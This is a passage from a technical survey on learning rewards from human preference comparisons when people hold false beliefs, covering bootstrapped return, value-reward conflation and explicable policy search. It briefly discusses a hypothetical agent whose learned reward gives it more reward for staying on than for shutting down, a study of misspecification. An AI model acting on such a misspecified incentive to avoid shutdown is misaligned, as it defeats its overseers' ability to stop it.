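The added terms are again potential shaping. Along a clip, they cancel except at the start, so every clip's score falls by Φ(s₀). Two clips with the same start lose the same amount, so the person's choice between them stays the same.

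In an endless task, the added terms sum to a bounded total, so they cannot change any policy's average reward. They can still change the ranking of policies with equal averages, which matters if the robot can stop in different places. In the corridor, let Φ be the mistaken person's own values. V′ is then zero everywhere, and the altered reward now contains the false belief. Fetching the treasure is worth 12 under the real reward but 12 + 0 − 18 = −6 under the altered reward. Stepping left and switching off is worth −1 under the real reward but −1 + 19 − 18 = 0 under the altered reward, so a robot that can switch itself off would do so in cell 1.

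Very short clips are worse. If the reward depends only on the state and each clip shows one step from a shared start, r(s₀) cancels. The choices then give information about V but not about r, so every reward fits them equally well. Longer clips bring later rewards into the comparison, and pairs with different starts give information about Φ. The theorem's proof uses pairs with different starts and a shared end, which is probably the best design in practice too.

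### Fitting the reward and the value

The learning algorithm is simple. It adjusts r and V by gradient descent to minimise

−Σ log σ(score of the chosen clip − score of the rejected clip)

where σ is the logistic function and the sum covers every recorded choice. Both functions can be tables or the outputs of a neural network. Unlike SERD and GeReL, this method does no planning until the agent acts. In return, it provides no estimate of T_H that the agent could use to predict what the person expects in a new environment.

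Marklund and Van Roy tested the algorithm on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top-right corner and stay there, and both thought each step towards it succeeded 90% of the time. One knew about the walls, while the other believed the grid wrapped around. For the first person, the bottom-left corner is eight steps from the goal, which gives it a relative value of about −8.9. The second person believes it is two steps away, which gives it a relative value of about −2.2.

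The clips followed random movements for three steps. The researchers removed pairs that ended in the same state to make the problem harder. The learner recovered the shared reward from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons, a lot for 25 rewards and 25 values, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning significantly, because expectations then had more influence on each choice. Making all the clips end in the same state sped up learning, most of all when the values were large.

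### If people score clips differently

The simulated people followed the model exactly, but real people may not. Marklund and Van Roy worked out what reward each learner would recover, with unlimited data, from people who used each of the three scores. They assumed the learner has access to T where needed. The table shows whether the learned reward is guaranteed to match the person's goals.

| Score the person uses | Partial-return learner | Cumulative-advantage learner | Bootstrapped-return learner |
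|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, accurate beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the other models in every row. It includes partial return as the special case in which V is zero. But it fails when people with false beliefs judge decisions instead of outcomes, because the learner can then set V to zero and treat their mistaken advantages as rewards. On the two-route floor, bootstrapped return predicts that people will prefer a dry crossing to the long route, since both clips end at the goal. The value term cannot explain why a person who thinks the crossing was reckless but lucky will choose the long route.

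Existing experiments do not settle whether people judge by regret or by bootstrapped return. Knox and colleagues' study used a deterministic task, in which regret equals V*(s₀) minus the bootstrapped return with optimal values, so the two models agree whenever both clips start in the same state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also taught participants how the task worked, which leaves little room for false beliefs, and they left bootstrapped return to future work.

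Their results suggest that the answer depends partly on the interface. They showed each of 124 participants the clips' partial returns, the clips' regrets or no score, and seeing a score moved participants' preferences towards it. Training people to use a score had the same effect. On a new task, participants trained to use partial return still followed it more closely than the control group did, but those trained to use regret did not follow regret more closely. A designer might keep people's beliefs out of the data by asking them to ignore the future, but the rewards learned from people trained to use partial return were comparatively poor.

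Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would let the model also cover one version of regret. If the learner can fit that term freely, it can absorb any Φ(s₀), so even pairs with different starts would no longer determine the reward. Van Roy (2025) raises another difficulty in *Reward Learning*, which is that people may track different features of a situation from those in the agent's state description. V(s_T) can represent their expectations only if s_T contains what those expectations depend on.

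More recent papers agree that people look ahead but differ on how to model this. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished answer by imagining how it will continue, but favours regret as the model of their judgments. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, reply that regret requires people to know the best policy, whereas they may be able to extrapolate the behaviour they are watching. They score a clip of length L by its discounted reward plus γ^(L−1) times an estimate of future return.

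SP3O trains the policy directly from preferences and never separates r from V. It assumes that the person's estimate is within a fixed distance of the truth, so it tolerates small errors but doesn't remove them. Longer clips reduce the influence of these errors. At γ = 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.61 in a 50-step clip and 0.14 in a 200-step clip. But clips can be too long according to the analysis, and people need more effort to compare long ones.

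### When the learner mistakes means for ends

Leaving out the value term can cause serious harm even if the person's beliefs are accurate. Someone who wants a robot to fetch a treasure likes to see it approach, and a partial-return learner can explain this only by rewarding the approach itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse the consequences. They distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which matter only because of what they lead to. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from its scale and a constant, it is a mixture of reward and optimal value:

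r̂ = (1 − κ) r_H + κ V*

The degree of conflation, κ, is above 0 and at most 1.

Their example has three states. The robot spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε and reaches an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. Always moving on is the best policy and earns an average of ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) per step. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which earns −1 per step.

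With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy earns about 1.12 per step. The instrumental goal has a high value because the large reward is one step away. If κ exceeds about 0.13, staying there looks best under r̂, because the robot can collect the misplaced reward at every step, whereas each visit to the terminal goal leads to a long wait. The robot then loses 1 per step forever. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, a κ of just over 0.011 is enough, and the average falls from 9.8 to −1. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so a larger M increases the loss and reduces the amount of conflation needed to cause it. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed κ produces the worst outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough; M above 9/κ² and ε below κ/3 are sufficient.

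Ordinary reward learning can completely conflate reward with value. Suppose people score clips by bootstrapped return, but the learner assumes they use partial return and adds up the rewards of the states in each clip, including the last. If every pair compares two single steps from the same state, and the pairs link all the states together, the learned reward equals V plus a constant, whether or not V is accurate. In the three-state example with accurate values and ε = 1/15, the robot then settles on the worst policy whenever M exceeds about 1.08. With longer clips, the learned reward is a blend of reward and value.

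Potential shaping would not cause this failure, because it subtracts the bonus when the robot leaves a state and adds nothing while the robot stays. A reward equal to V adds the bonus at every step. Switching to bootstrapped return would stop the learner from mistaking V for the reward, but the learner would also need longer clips, because these one-step comparisons contain no information about r. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example a small remaining error is enough to cause the full loss.

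They see a similar failure in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder. This fits the theory, but the game is hard to explore, so the agent may have stalled for other reasons. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect real learned rewards will rarely be exact mixtures of r_H and V*. They think the danger is greatest when the agent can rarely revisit the states people want but can easily return to states with high value but little reward of their own. In one of their hypothetical cases, a person wants an agent to shut down. If the learned reward gives credit for steps towards shutting down, the agent can collect more reward by staying on.

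## Turning beliefs into a surrogate reward

Marklund and Van Roy discard the value term, along with any false beliefs it reflects. An agent that has to behave as people expect needs to keep those beliefs in its objective. Gong and Zhang do this with the surrogate reward in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022).

### Planning to meet expectations

Their method, EPS, extends earlier work on explicable planning. An ordinary robot planner looks for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, added a penalty for departing from what an observer expects:

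minimise cost(plan) + α × distance(plan, expected plan)

The weight α sets how much a departure from the expected plan counts. Since nobody can observe the expected plan directly, Zhang and colleagues learned the distance from labels. For each action in a set of sample plans, a person names the task the action seems to serve, or leaves the label blank if they see no purpose. A statistical model then predicts the labels for new plans, and a plan's explicability is the share of its actions with a predicted task label.

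They tested this on a robot that stacks blocks into a tower. Heavy blocks take the robot more effort to lift but look the same as light ones, so the least-effort plan can seem roundabout. Thirteen people watched videos of an explicable plan and a least-effort plan for each of eight problems. They saw a purpose in 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% of those in the least-effort plans. On average, they rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the least-effort plans 6.92. The researchers had picked problems where the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks.

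*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) starts from an explicit model of what people expect. For a simulated self-driving car, the model was based on the majority answers of 20 licensed drivers to questions about how such a car should behave, such as whether it should signal before changing lanes. A regression then predicted people's scores for a plan from how much its actions, states and causal links differed from those of the expected plan. Ten people preferred the resulting plans to cost-optimal ones on all 13 test problems, including seven where the preferred plan had a higher cost.

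Kulkarni and colleagues use the person's model only as a guide. They advise against having the robot simply follow the expected plan, because that plan may be very inefficient for the robot, or impossible.

Both methods assume that every action has only one possible result. If wind or ice can push the robot off course, the same policy can produce many trajectories, and the robot cannot choose which one the observer will see.

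### Comparing distributions of behaviour

EPS therefore compares probabilities. Let p_A(τ) be the probability that the agent produces trajectory τ when it follows its policy π in the real environment, and let p_H(τ) be the probability that the person gives to the same trajectory:

p_A(τ) = ρ(s₀) × Π_t π(a_t | s_t) T(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

p_H(τ) = ρ(s₀) × Π_t π_H(a_t | s_t) T_H(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

Here ρ gives the probability of each starting state, which is the same in both. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

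E[Σ_t γ^t r_A(s_t, a_t)] − λ KL(p_A ‖ p_H)

The first term is the average engineered return. The KL divergence is zero only if the agent's actions and their results occur exactly as often as the person expects. The weight λ sets how much return the agent will give up to reduce the divergence.

The divergence is the average of log p_A(τ) − log p_H(τ) over the agent's own trajectories. The starting probabilities cancel, and the logarithms turn the products into sums:

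KL(p_A ‖ p_H) = E Σ_t [log π(a_t | s_t) − log π_H(a_t | s_t) + log T(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t) − log T_H(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)]

Because the average covers only what the agent does, surprising behaviour raises the divergence much more than leaving out something the person expected. On the two-route floor, the person expects the long route 88% of the time. A robot that always takes the long route has a divergence of 0.13, while one that always takes the short route has a divergence of about 2.5. If the person considers an outcome impossible and it sometimes happens, the divergence is infinite. In practice, Gong and Zhang clip the learned values, which limits the penalty.

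This measure is stricter than explicability usually is. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, behaviour is explicable if it matches any one of the plans the person expects, and predictable if the person can also narrow down what the robot will do next. To minimise the divergence, the robot must also match how often the person expects each route, so it should take the short route on some trips because the person thinks it sometimes will. Someone who watches a single trip has no obvious reason to want that.

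The measure also does not account for how similar two trajectories look, as Gong and Zhang acknowledge. This fits poorly with their drone example, where the zigzag's advantage is that it looks more like a straight flight. The zigzag scores better on the divergence only if the person's beliefs happen to give its individual moves a higher probability.

### One function for both unknowns

The agent knows its own policy and can estimate T from experience. The unknown parts of the divergence are log T_H and log π_H, which always appear as a sum. Gong and Zhang call this sum the surrogate reward:

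u_H = log T_H(s′ | s, a) + log π_H(a | s)

Substituting it into the objective gives

maximise E Σ_t γ^t [r_A + λ(u_H + H_T + H_π)]

H_T is the entropy of the next state under the true dynamics, and H_π is the entropy of the agent's policy. Entropy is the average of −log probability, so it is higher when the result is harder to predict. The discount factor applies to every term, although the original divergence has no discounting. The agent therefore gives less weight to surprises late in a task.

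To learn u_H, the algorithm shows a person two clips and asks which is more expected. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each clip's score is its total u_H. Since u_H is a log-probability, the exponential of this score is the probability the person gives the clip, given where it starts. The model therefore assumes that people choose clips in proportion to these probabilities. On the two-route floor, the person gives the long route a probability of 0.88 and a dry crossing by the short route 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06, so the model predicts that they will call the long route more expected 94% of the time. Someone who always named the likelier clip would break this assumption, just as they would with the plausibility judgements in RENEW.

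Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and records what happens.
2. A neural network uses these records to estimate T, which the algorithm needs for H_T.
3. The algorithm picks pairs of recorded clips for which it is unsure of the person's answer, asks about them, and refits u_H.
4. The agent updates its policy using the combined reward.

Unlike SERD and GeReL, this algorithm never has to solve the person's planning problem. Gong and Zhang assume that people form their expectations in a roughly rational way, but the derivation does not depend on this assumption, because the comparisons involve only π_H and not the reasoning that produced it.

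### A surrogate that cannot see the outcome

In Proposition 1, Gong and Zhang claim that exactly one function u_H(s, a) makes exp(Σ u_H) reproduce the person's expected distribution over trajectories. But log T_H also depends on the next state. A function of only the state and action gives an action the same score whichever next state follows, and the network in their experiments receives only these two inputs.

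This problem does not appear when the person believes the slip chance is 0.5, because they consider a slip and a dry crossing equally likely. If they believed it was 0.2, they would consider a dry crossing four times as likely as a slip, and no function of the state and action could represent the difference. The proposition therefore holds only if the person thinks an action's possible results are all equally likely, or that there is only one.

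In the standard theory, Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) defines the probability of a trajectory as the product of the exponential of its total reward and the probability that the dynamics would produce it. The dynamics factor drops out only when the dynamics are deterministic. Gong and Zhang instead move this factor into the reward, so their reward must depend on the next state.

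The error does not invalidate their policy objective. The agent's next states follow T, so the objective needs only the average of u_H over those states:

ū_H(s, a) = log π_H(a | s) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) log T_H(s′ | s, a)

For any policy, ū_H and the exact u_H have the same expected total, so both lead to the same best policy, but they do not describe the same beliefs. With a believed slip chance of 0.2 and a true chance of 0.1, the second term for the short route is 0.9 log 0.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = −0.36. Its exponential is 0.70, which would be the believed probability of both a dry crossing and a slip, whereas the person gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

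The network would probably also fail to learn this average from the comparisons, because a logistic fit matches how often people choose a clip rather than averaging log-probabilities. Suppose the person thinks the slip chance is only 0.01, and each comparison shows one trip by each route. Under the correct average, the short route scores 2.43 higher than the long one, but a network without access to the outcome would converge to a difference of 1.88, which understates how expected the short route is.

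That calculation assumes that one in ten short-route clips shows a slip, as in reality, but the algorithm selects clips by uncertainty, so the proportion could be quite different. The average also depends on T, so the learner must refit it if the floor becomes more slippery, even if the person's beliefs stay the same. Giving the network the next state as a third input would avoid all of these problems, and an exact u_H of that kind would also determine T_H and π_H separately.

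### Unpredictable places and misunderstood places

Gong and Zhang interpret H_T as an incentive to prefer the more random parts of an environment. They reason that the choice of action matters less there, so the agent's trajectory is more likely to match the person's expectation even if the two policies differ. This incentive would be worrying in a delivery robot because it would give the robot a reason to seek out ice.

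The incentive exists only if u_H stays the same as H_T rises. Yet u_H contains log T_H, and the two dynamics terms combine into one:

Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) log T_H(s′ | s, a) + H_T(s, a) = −KL(T ‖ T_H)

The right-hand side is zero wherever the person's beliefs are correct, however random the outcomes are there. Suppose a robot on gravel ends up in any of eight cells with equal probability, and the person knows this. H_T adds log 8 (about 2.08), and log T_H subtracts the same amount. On smooth ground, where the result is certain, both terms are zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer one surface to the other.

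If the person falsely believed that one of the cells had a probability of 0.5 and that the other seven shared the rest equally, each step on gravel would incur a penalty of λ × 0.32. The full objective therefore steers the agent away from places the person misunderstands, and treats calm and random places the same if the person understands them equally well. Gong and Zhang draw part of this conclusion, noting that the agent has an incentive to avoid areas where the two sets of dynamics differ.

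The same term appears in work on robots that train in a simulator. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) corrects the simulator's reward by adding the logarithm of a transition's probability in the target environment minus the logarithm of its probability in the simulator. The correction is zero where the two probabilities are equal and negative for transitions that the simulator makes too likely. EPS replaces the simulator with the real world and the target environment with the person's beliefs. Apart from discounting, the two objectives are the same when λ is 1 and the task reward is r_A + log π_H. Eysenbach and colleagues train classifiers on transitions from both environments, but Gong and Zhang need comparisons because the transitions a person imagines can't be recorded.

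Gong and Zhang's intuition about random places would be more convincing if people could see only where the robot goes. If every action scatters the robot in the same way on gravel, it is hard for people to notice that it chose a different one. But Gong and Zhang assume that people also see the actions, so the divergence counts every unexpected action in full.

The cancellation also requires u_H to keep its original scale. Gong and Zhang normalise the learned function but leave H_T on its own scale. If normalising halved u_H, each step on gravel would carry a net bonus of λ × 1.04 even if the person understood the gravel perfectly, and a trained agent could then seek out randomness.

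*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025), a successor to EPS that adds safety constraints, drops both entropy terms. The agent then keeps to a narrower range of behaviour, which may be what an observer of a single trip wants. But if u_H still contains log T_H, nothing offsets that term on gravel, so the agent loses λ × 2.08 per step there. This gives it a reason to prefer predictable surroundings even when the person has no false beliefs.

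### What λ does

The two-route floor shows how λ affects the agent's choice. Let the engineered return match the person's real goals, so that the short route is worth −2 and the long route −4. With the exact u_H and both entropy terms, the best policy takes each route with probability proportional to

π_H(route) × exp(return / λ − KL(T ‖ T_H))

The long route has a certain result that the person understands, so its divergence is zero. For the short route, the true slip chance is 0.1 and the believed chance is 0.5, which gives 0.1 log(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.9 log(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.37. The person expects the long route with log-odds of 2, so the robot's log-odds of taking it are

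2 + 0.37 + (−4 + 2) / λ = 2.37 − 2 / λ

| λ | Log-odds of the long route | Chance of the long route | Average real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.63 | 0.4% | −2.01 |
| 0.5 | −1.63 | 16% | −2.33 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 59% | −3.18 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 80% | −3.59 |
| Very large | 2.37 | 91% | −3.83 |

The robot's preferred route changes when λ is about 0.84. With a very large λ, the robot takes the long route 91% of the time, more often than the 88% the person expects. If it took the long route 88% of the time, its route choices would match the person's expectations, but too few of its short trips would end in a slip. Taking the misunderstood short route slightly less often brings the whole distribution of trajectories closer to what the person expects.

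λ acts as an exchange rate between rewards and log-probabilities. If the designer doubled every engineered reward, the change of route would move to a λ of about 1.69, although neither the task nor the person had changed. Hanni and colleagues cite this difference in scale as a reason why λ is hard to set. They also point out that no λ above zero guarantees any particular level of task performance.

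Normalising u_H makes λ even harder to interpret, because the surrogate's units then depend on the data. It also sets the per-step constant, which comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine. This constant matters in a task that can end.

Gong and Zhang chose λ by hand for each of their tasks. In *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, Gong (2022) suggests varying it from state to state according to how far the person's beliefs are from the true dynamics. That would let an agent defer to the person only in some situations, but it would require estimating that difference, which EPS avoids.

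### Pits, ice and sand

Gong and Zhang first tested EPS with simulated people on four 7-by-7 maps, where a robot moved continuously with some random error. The robot received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, -100 for falling into a pit, and -1 for every step. It also received a reward for moving towards the goal.

On the first two maps, the simulated person believed the robot was likely to fall into a pit whenever it came near one, although its movements were equally reliable everywhere. The second map had a way round the pit on either side. The other two maps offered a sandy path and an icy path with a pit at its end. The person thought the robot would slip on the ice and handle the sand easily. In fact, it handled ice well, but the sand trapped it on one map and slowed it on the other.

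The researchers compared EPS with three other methods. One learned only from the engineered reward, using a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic. Another used the comparisons as its only source of reward. The third, policy shaping, learned a separate policy from each source and multiplied the two policies' probabilities.

With λ between 2.0 and 2.8, the EPS robot made a detour around each pit, while the robot trained only on the engineered reward took the shortest path. The EPS robot used the ice despite the person's expectations when the sand was a trap, but took the sandy path when the sand only slowed it down. When the simulated people had no false beliefs, the EPS robot behaved like the robot trained only on the engineered reward.

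The table gives the average return over 100 runs, followed by the reported explicability score.

| Map | EPS | Engineered reward only | Comparisons only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, one way round | 95.53 / 94.87 | 97.46 / 92.57 | 74.51 / 73.01 | 93.91 / 89.17 |
| Pit, two ways round | 94.07 / 92.10 | 95.65 / 91.00 | 23.28 / 20.94 | 95.55 / 90.66 |
| Ice, or sand that traps | 96.80 / 94.72 | 94.47 / 91.88 | −50.76 / −50.79 | −178.76 / −181.46 |
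| Ice, or sand that slows | 92.37 / 92.17 | 93.27 / 90.77 | 26.52 / 26.49 | 90.11 / 90.11 |

Gong and Zhang report computing the explicability scores as the negative KL divergence, but this cannot be correct, because the negative KL divergence is never above zero and most of the scores are near 90. Every score is equal to the return beside it or slightly lower, so they may have added the negative divergence to the return. Gong's dissertation does not settle this, because its table of explicability scores contains exactly the same numbers as the table of returns.

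If that explanation is right, the gap between the two numbers measures how far the robot departed from the person's expectations. EPS has a smaller gap than the robot with only the engineered reward on all four maps, which would support the method. But the paper's claim that EPS is the most explicable method everywhere would be wrong, because on the map where sand is a trap, EPS has a gap of 2.08, compared with 0.03 for the robot that learned only from comparisons. The larger gap makes sense, because the EPS robot took the icy path there and the person expected the sandy one.

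On the same map, EPS got a higher return than the method that optimised only the engineered reward, so differences of two or three points in return may come from the training process.

The comparison with policy shaping seems slightly unfair, because Gong and Zhang tuned λ for each map but tested a version of policy shaping that has no such weight. They say policy shaping fails on the map with the trap because probabilities of (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) multiply to an even choice. Squaring one of the policies before multiplying would break the tie in that policy's favour, and they accept that a weight of this kind might have a similar effect to λ.

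### Braking on a slippery road

Gong and Zhang also ran a study with people, in which a simulated self-driving car has to react when the car in front brakes suddenly. The road is slippery with sleet, so braking works poorly and changing lanes is more effective.

Fifteen people took part in the training phase, and 14 passed an attention check. They rated how much four aspects of driving mattered to them, and the researchers used the average ratings as the weights in the engineered reward. Distance to the car in front had the highest average, at 4.57 out of 5. Participants also saw how well the car braked on a normal road, then chose the clip that best matched how they expected it to brake in sleet. Twelve of the 14 chose a clip in which braking still worked well. The participants' comparisons between other clips provided the data for u_H.

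A new group then watched the trained cars, knowing that the road was slippery, and 11 people gave valid ratings from 1 to 10.

| Method | What the car does | Mean rating (standard deviation) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPS, λ = 2 | Brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 (2.4) | 11.0 |
| Comparisons only | Brakes and stays in lane, coming dangerously close | 5.9 (2.2) | 9.6 |
| Engineered reward only | Changes lane immediately | 5.0 (2.3) | 11.9 |

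An analysis of variance found a significant difference among the three cars (F(2, 30) = 3.665, p = 0.037). Its 30 error degrees of freedom imply 33 independent ratings, but the same 11 people rated all three cars. A test that accounted for this would have 20. Ignoring the repetition often makes a test less sensitive, because some people give high ratings to everything. The correct p-value could therefore well be lower, but checking this would require the individual ratings. Gong reports the same averages but counts 15 valid raters, which would not fit the published test.

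The researchers did not publish tests comparing pairs of cars. Rough t-tests on the published averages, which treat the ratings as independent, give p-values of about 0.02 for EPS against the most efficient car, which changed lanes immediately, and 0.10 against the car that followed people's expectations alone, which only braked. This is reasonable evidence that people liked the EPS car more than the most efficient one, and weaker evidence that they liked it more than the one that only braked.

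It is less clear whether they found it more expected, because the paper describes the final ratings as a measure of preference. The training data is similarly ambiguous. The paper says participants chose the more expected clip, while its supplement says they chose the behaviour they preferred. A driver may expect a car to brake too late and still dislike it, so the two questions could produce different surrogate rewards.

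The study also provides little evidence about how EPS handles uncertain outcomes. The paper describes driving in sleet as more random, but according to the supplement the simulated vehicles move deterministically. If so, H_T had no real role in this task.

Gong and Zhang interpret the low rating for the immediate lane change as further evidence that people overestimated the car's brakes. Based on the importance ratings, people should have preferred that manoeuvre, and the false belief would explain why they disliked it. But a sudden swerve might also seem unpleasant to someone who knows how a car behaves in sleet. Showing a second group of raters how poorly the car brakes on a slippery road would have helped distinguish these explanations.

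## When separate, joint and surrogate learning give the same answer

Two-stage learning, joint learning and surrogate rewards can produce different agents when learning from the same person. Sometimes a designer only needs two methods to produce the same behaviour. A designer who wants the agent to pursue the person's goals also needs them to give the same estimate of r_H, and one who expects the environment to change may need to recover T_H later.

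### Absorbing a false belief into the reward

Suppose a person plans with r_H and T_H, and let V be the soft value function that results. Now define a new reward:

r′(s, a) = r_H(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ [T_H(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

An agent that plans with r′ and the true dynamics has exactly the policy the person expects. To check this, use V as the value function of the agent's problem. Each action is then worth

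r′(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = r_H(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T_H(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = Q(s, a)

The terms in T cancel and leave the person's own Q-values. The log-sum-exp of these Q-values is V, so V solves the agent's soft Bellman equations, which have only one solution when γ is below 1. The same argument applies to someone who always takes the best action, with the ordinary optimal value in place of V.

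This reward is one of many. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces π with v as its value function:

r_v(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Choosing v = V gives r′. Since v can be anything, a learner that assumes matched dynamics can always find a reward that fits, however strange the person's beliefs are.

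If slipping on the two-route floor is a state with penalty P, and the long route's reward is fixed at −4, then the reward for setting out on the short route must be −6 + 0.1P to fit the person's choices. An agent with these rewards prefers the short route on a new floor only if the chance of slipping there is below 0.1 − 2/P.

| Reward | Penalty for slipping | Reward for setting out on the short route | Takes the short route if the slip chance is below |
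|---|---|---|---|
| r′ | 10 | −5 | Never |
| Fitted, with the walking cost known | 50 | −1 | 0.06 |
| Fitted, with a larger penalty | 100 | 4 | 0.08 |
| The person's own reward | 10 | −1 | 0.3 |

r′ keeps the true penalty and adds a charge of 4 for setting out, so the robot avoids the short route even on a perfectly dry floor. A larger penalty raises the threshold, but never above 0.1, because every fitted reward has to make the long route better on the original floor. The person's own reward does not fit these choices under T, so no amount of data would lead this learner to it.

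The equivalence also ends if the person's beliefs change. Someone who learned that the true slip chance was 0.1 would start taking the short route 88% of the time, but every fitted reward would still predict 12%. Gong describes a similar problem with a waterproof delivery robot whose user thinks rain could damage it. The user prefers covered paths in the rain, and the robot learns to value covered paths in themselves, so it uses them in sunshine too.

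With v = 0, the reward is log π(a | s). Cao and colleagues point out that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning in effect makes this choice, which treats the demonstrator as never looking ahead. The surrogate reward in Gong and Zhang's EPS contains the same term. If the agent's only reward were log π_H plus the usual bonus for randomising, it would follow π_H under any dynamics. The robot would take the long route 88% of the time on both dry concrete and ice.

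Restricting the reward can break the equivalence. Cao and colleagues show that a reward that depends only on the state can reproduce a policy only if some v satisfies the following equation for every state s and every pair of actions a and b:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = γ Σ_s′ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, b)] v(s′)

In a 7-by-7 grid with four actions, this gives 147 independent equations in 49 unknowns, so most policies have no solution. Suppose the robot can cross the short route with a slow gait or a fast one, and slips 10% of the time with either. The person thinks it slips 20% of the time with the slow gait and 50% with the fast one, so with a penalty of 10 for slipping, they prefer the slow gait with log-odds of 3. Under T, both gaits lead to the same states with the same probabilities, so every state-only reward makes them equally attractive. The designer can therefore infer from these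 choices that the matched-dynamics assumption is wrong, provided they are sure that the person doesn't prefer either gait for its own sake. Similarly, GeReL could detect reversed commands because its reward was a weighted sum of state features.

### When two-stage and joint estimates match

Let D₁ be the person's behaviour on tasks with known rewards and D₂ their behaviour on the new task. Assume that the prior treats r_H and T_H as independent. A Bayesian version of each method produces a distribution over beliefs and rewards:

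Two-stage: p(T_H | D₁) × p(r_H | T_H, D₂)

Joint: p(T_H | D₁, D₂) × p(r_H | T_H, D₂)

The methods differ only in how much weight they give each belief, which the joint learner alone updates with the new data. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each weight by

m(T_H) = ∫ p(D₂ | r, T_H) p(r) dr

and rescales the results to sum to 1. This quantity is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the new data averaged over every reward the prior allows. The two distributions are identical exactly when m has the same value for every belief that D₁ leaves possible.

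This is trivially true if the known tasks leave only one possible belief, but it can also be true when they leave many. Suppose the penalty on the two-route floor is known to be 10, but the cost c of walking the short route is unknown, with a flat prior over all real numbers. The log-odds of the long route are c + 10p − 4, so raising the believed slip chance p by 0.1 has the same effect as raising c by 1. Because the prior on c is flat, m is the same for every p, as long as the person has taken each route at least once.

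The prior can make the methods disagree even when the new choices cannot separate beliefs from goals. In the example with a known walking cost and an unknown penalty, suppose the prior is now flat over all positive penalties and the known tasks leave slip chances of 0.25 and 0.5 equally likely. Many choices on the floor then establish that the product of slip chance and penalty is close to 5, so the penalty is about 20 if the slip chance is 0.25 and about 10 if it is 0.5. Both explanations fit the choices equally well, but a small error in the product allows a range of penalties twice as wide at 0.25 as at 0.5, so m is twice as large at 0.25.

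The joint learner therefore gives the lower slip chance a probability of two thirds, while the two-stage learner leaves it at one half. Their average penalties are about 16.7 and 15. More choices on this floor would not remove the difference, but a prior spread evenly over a wide range of the logarithm of the penalty would remove almost all of it. The difference comes from the designer's prior and is not evidence about the person. It is also small if the known tasks are informative. With 100 choices on the cheap-load task, the joint learner's average slip chance would move by less than 0.01.

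The answers differ more when the new data are informative about beliefs. Suppose the data also include choices at the steep ramp, where the robot is certain to slip and the person takes the −9 detour 88% of the time. A believed slip chance of 0.5 on the original floor and a penalty of 10 explain both sets of choices. If the believed chance is 0.25, the best compromise is a penalty of about 11.8, which wrongly predicts that the person takes each route on the original floor about half the time. After 20 typical choices of each kind, the joint learner assigns 0.25 a probability thousands of times lower than that of 0.5, while the two-stage learner still assigns 0.25 a probability of one half.

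Joint learning is better here if its model of the ramp is right. But the same choices could come from someone who believes 0.25, has a penalty of 20 and thinks the ramp causes a slip only half the time. In that case, the joint learner would rule out the true belief, which the two-stage learner would keep. Gong and Zhang argue that a learner should infer beliefs and rewards together because they are so tightly coupled in people's feedback. That is good advice when the designer trusts the model of the new task. Otherwise, estimating beliefs without the new data gives some protection against errors in that model.

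### Splitting a surrogate into beliefs and behaviour

An exact surrogate reward that takes the next state as an input holds the same information as separate estimates of T_H and π_H. It is the sum of log T_H and log π_H, and the probabilities in T_H sum to 1 over the next states, so

Σ_s′ exp u_H(s, a, s′) = π_H(a | s)

exp u_H(s, a, s′) / π_H(a | s) = T_H(s′ | s, a)

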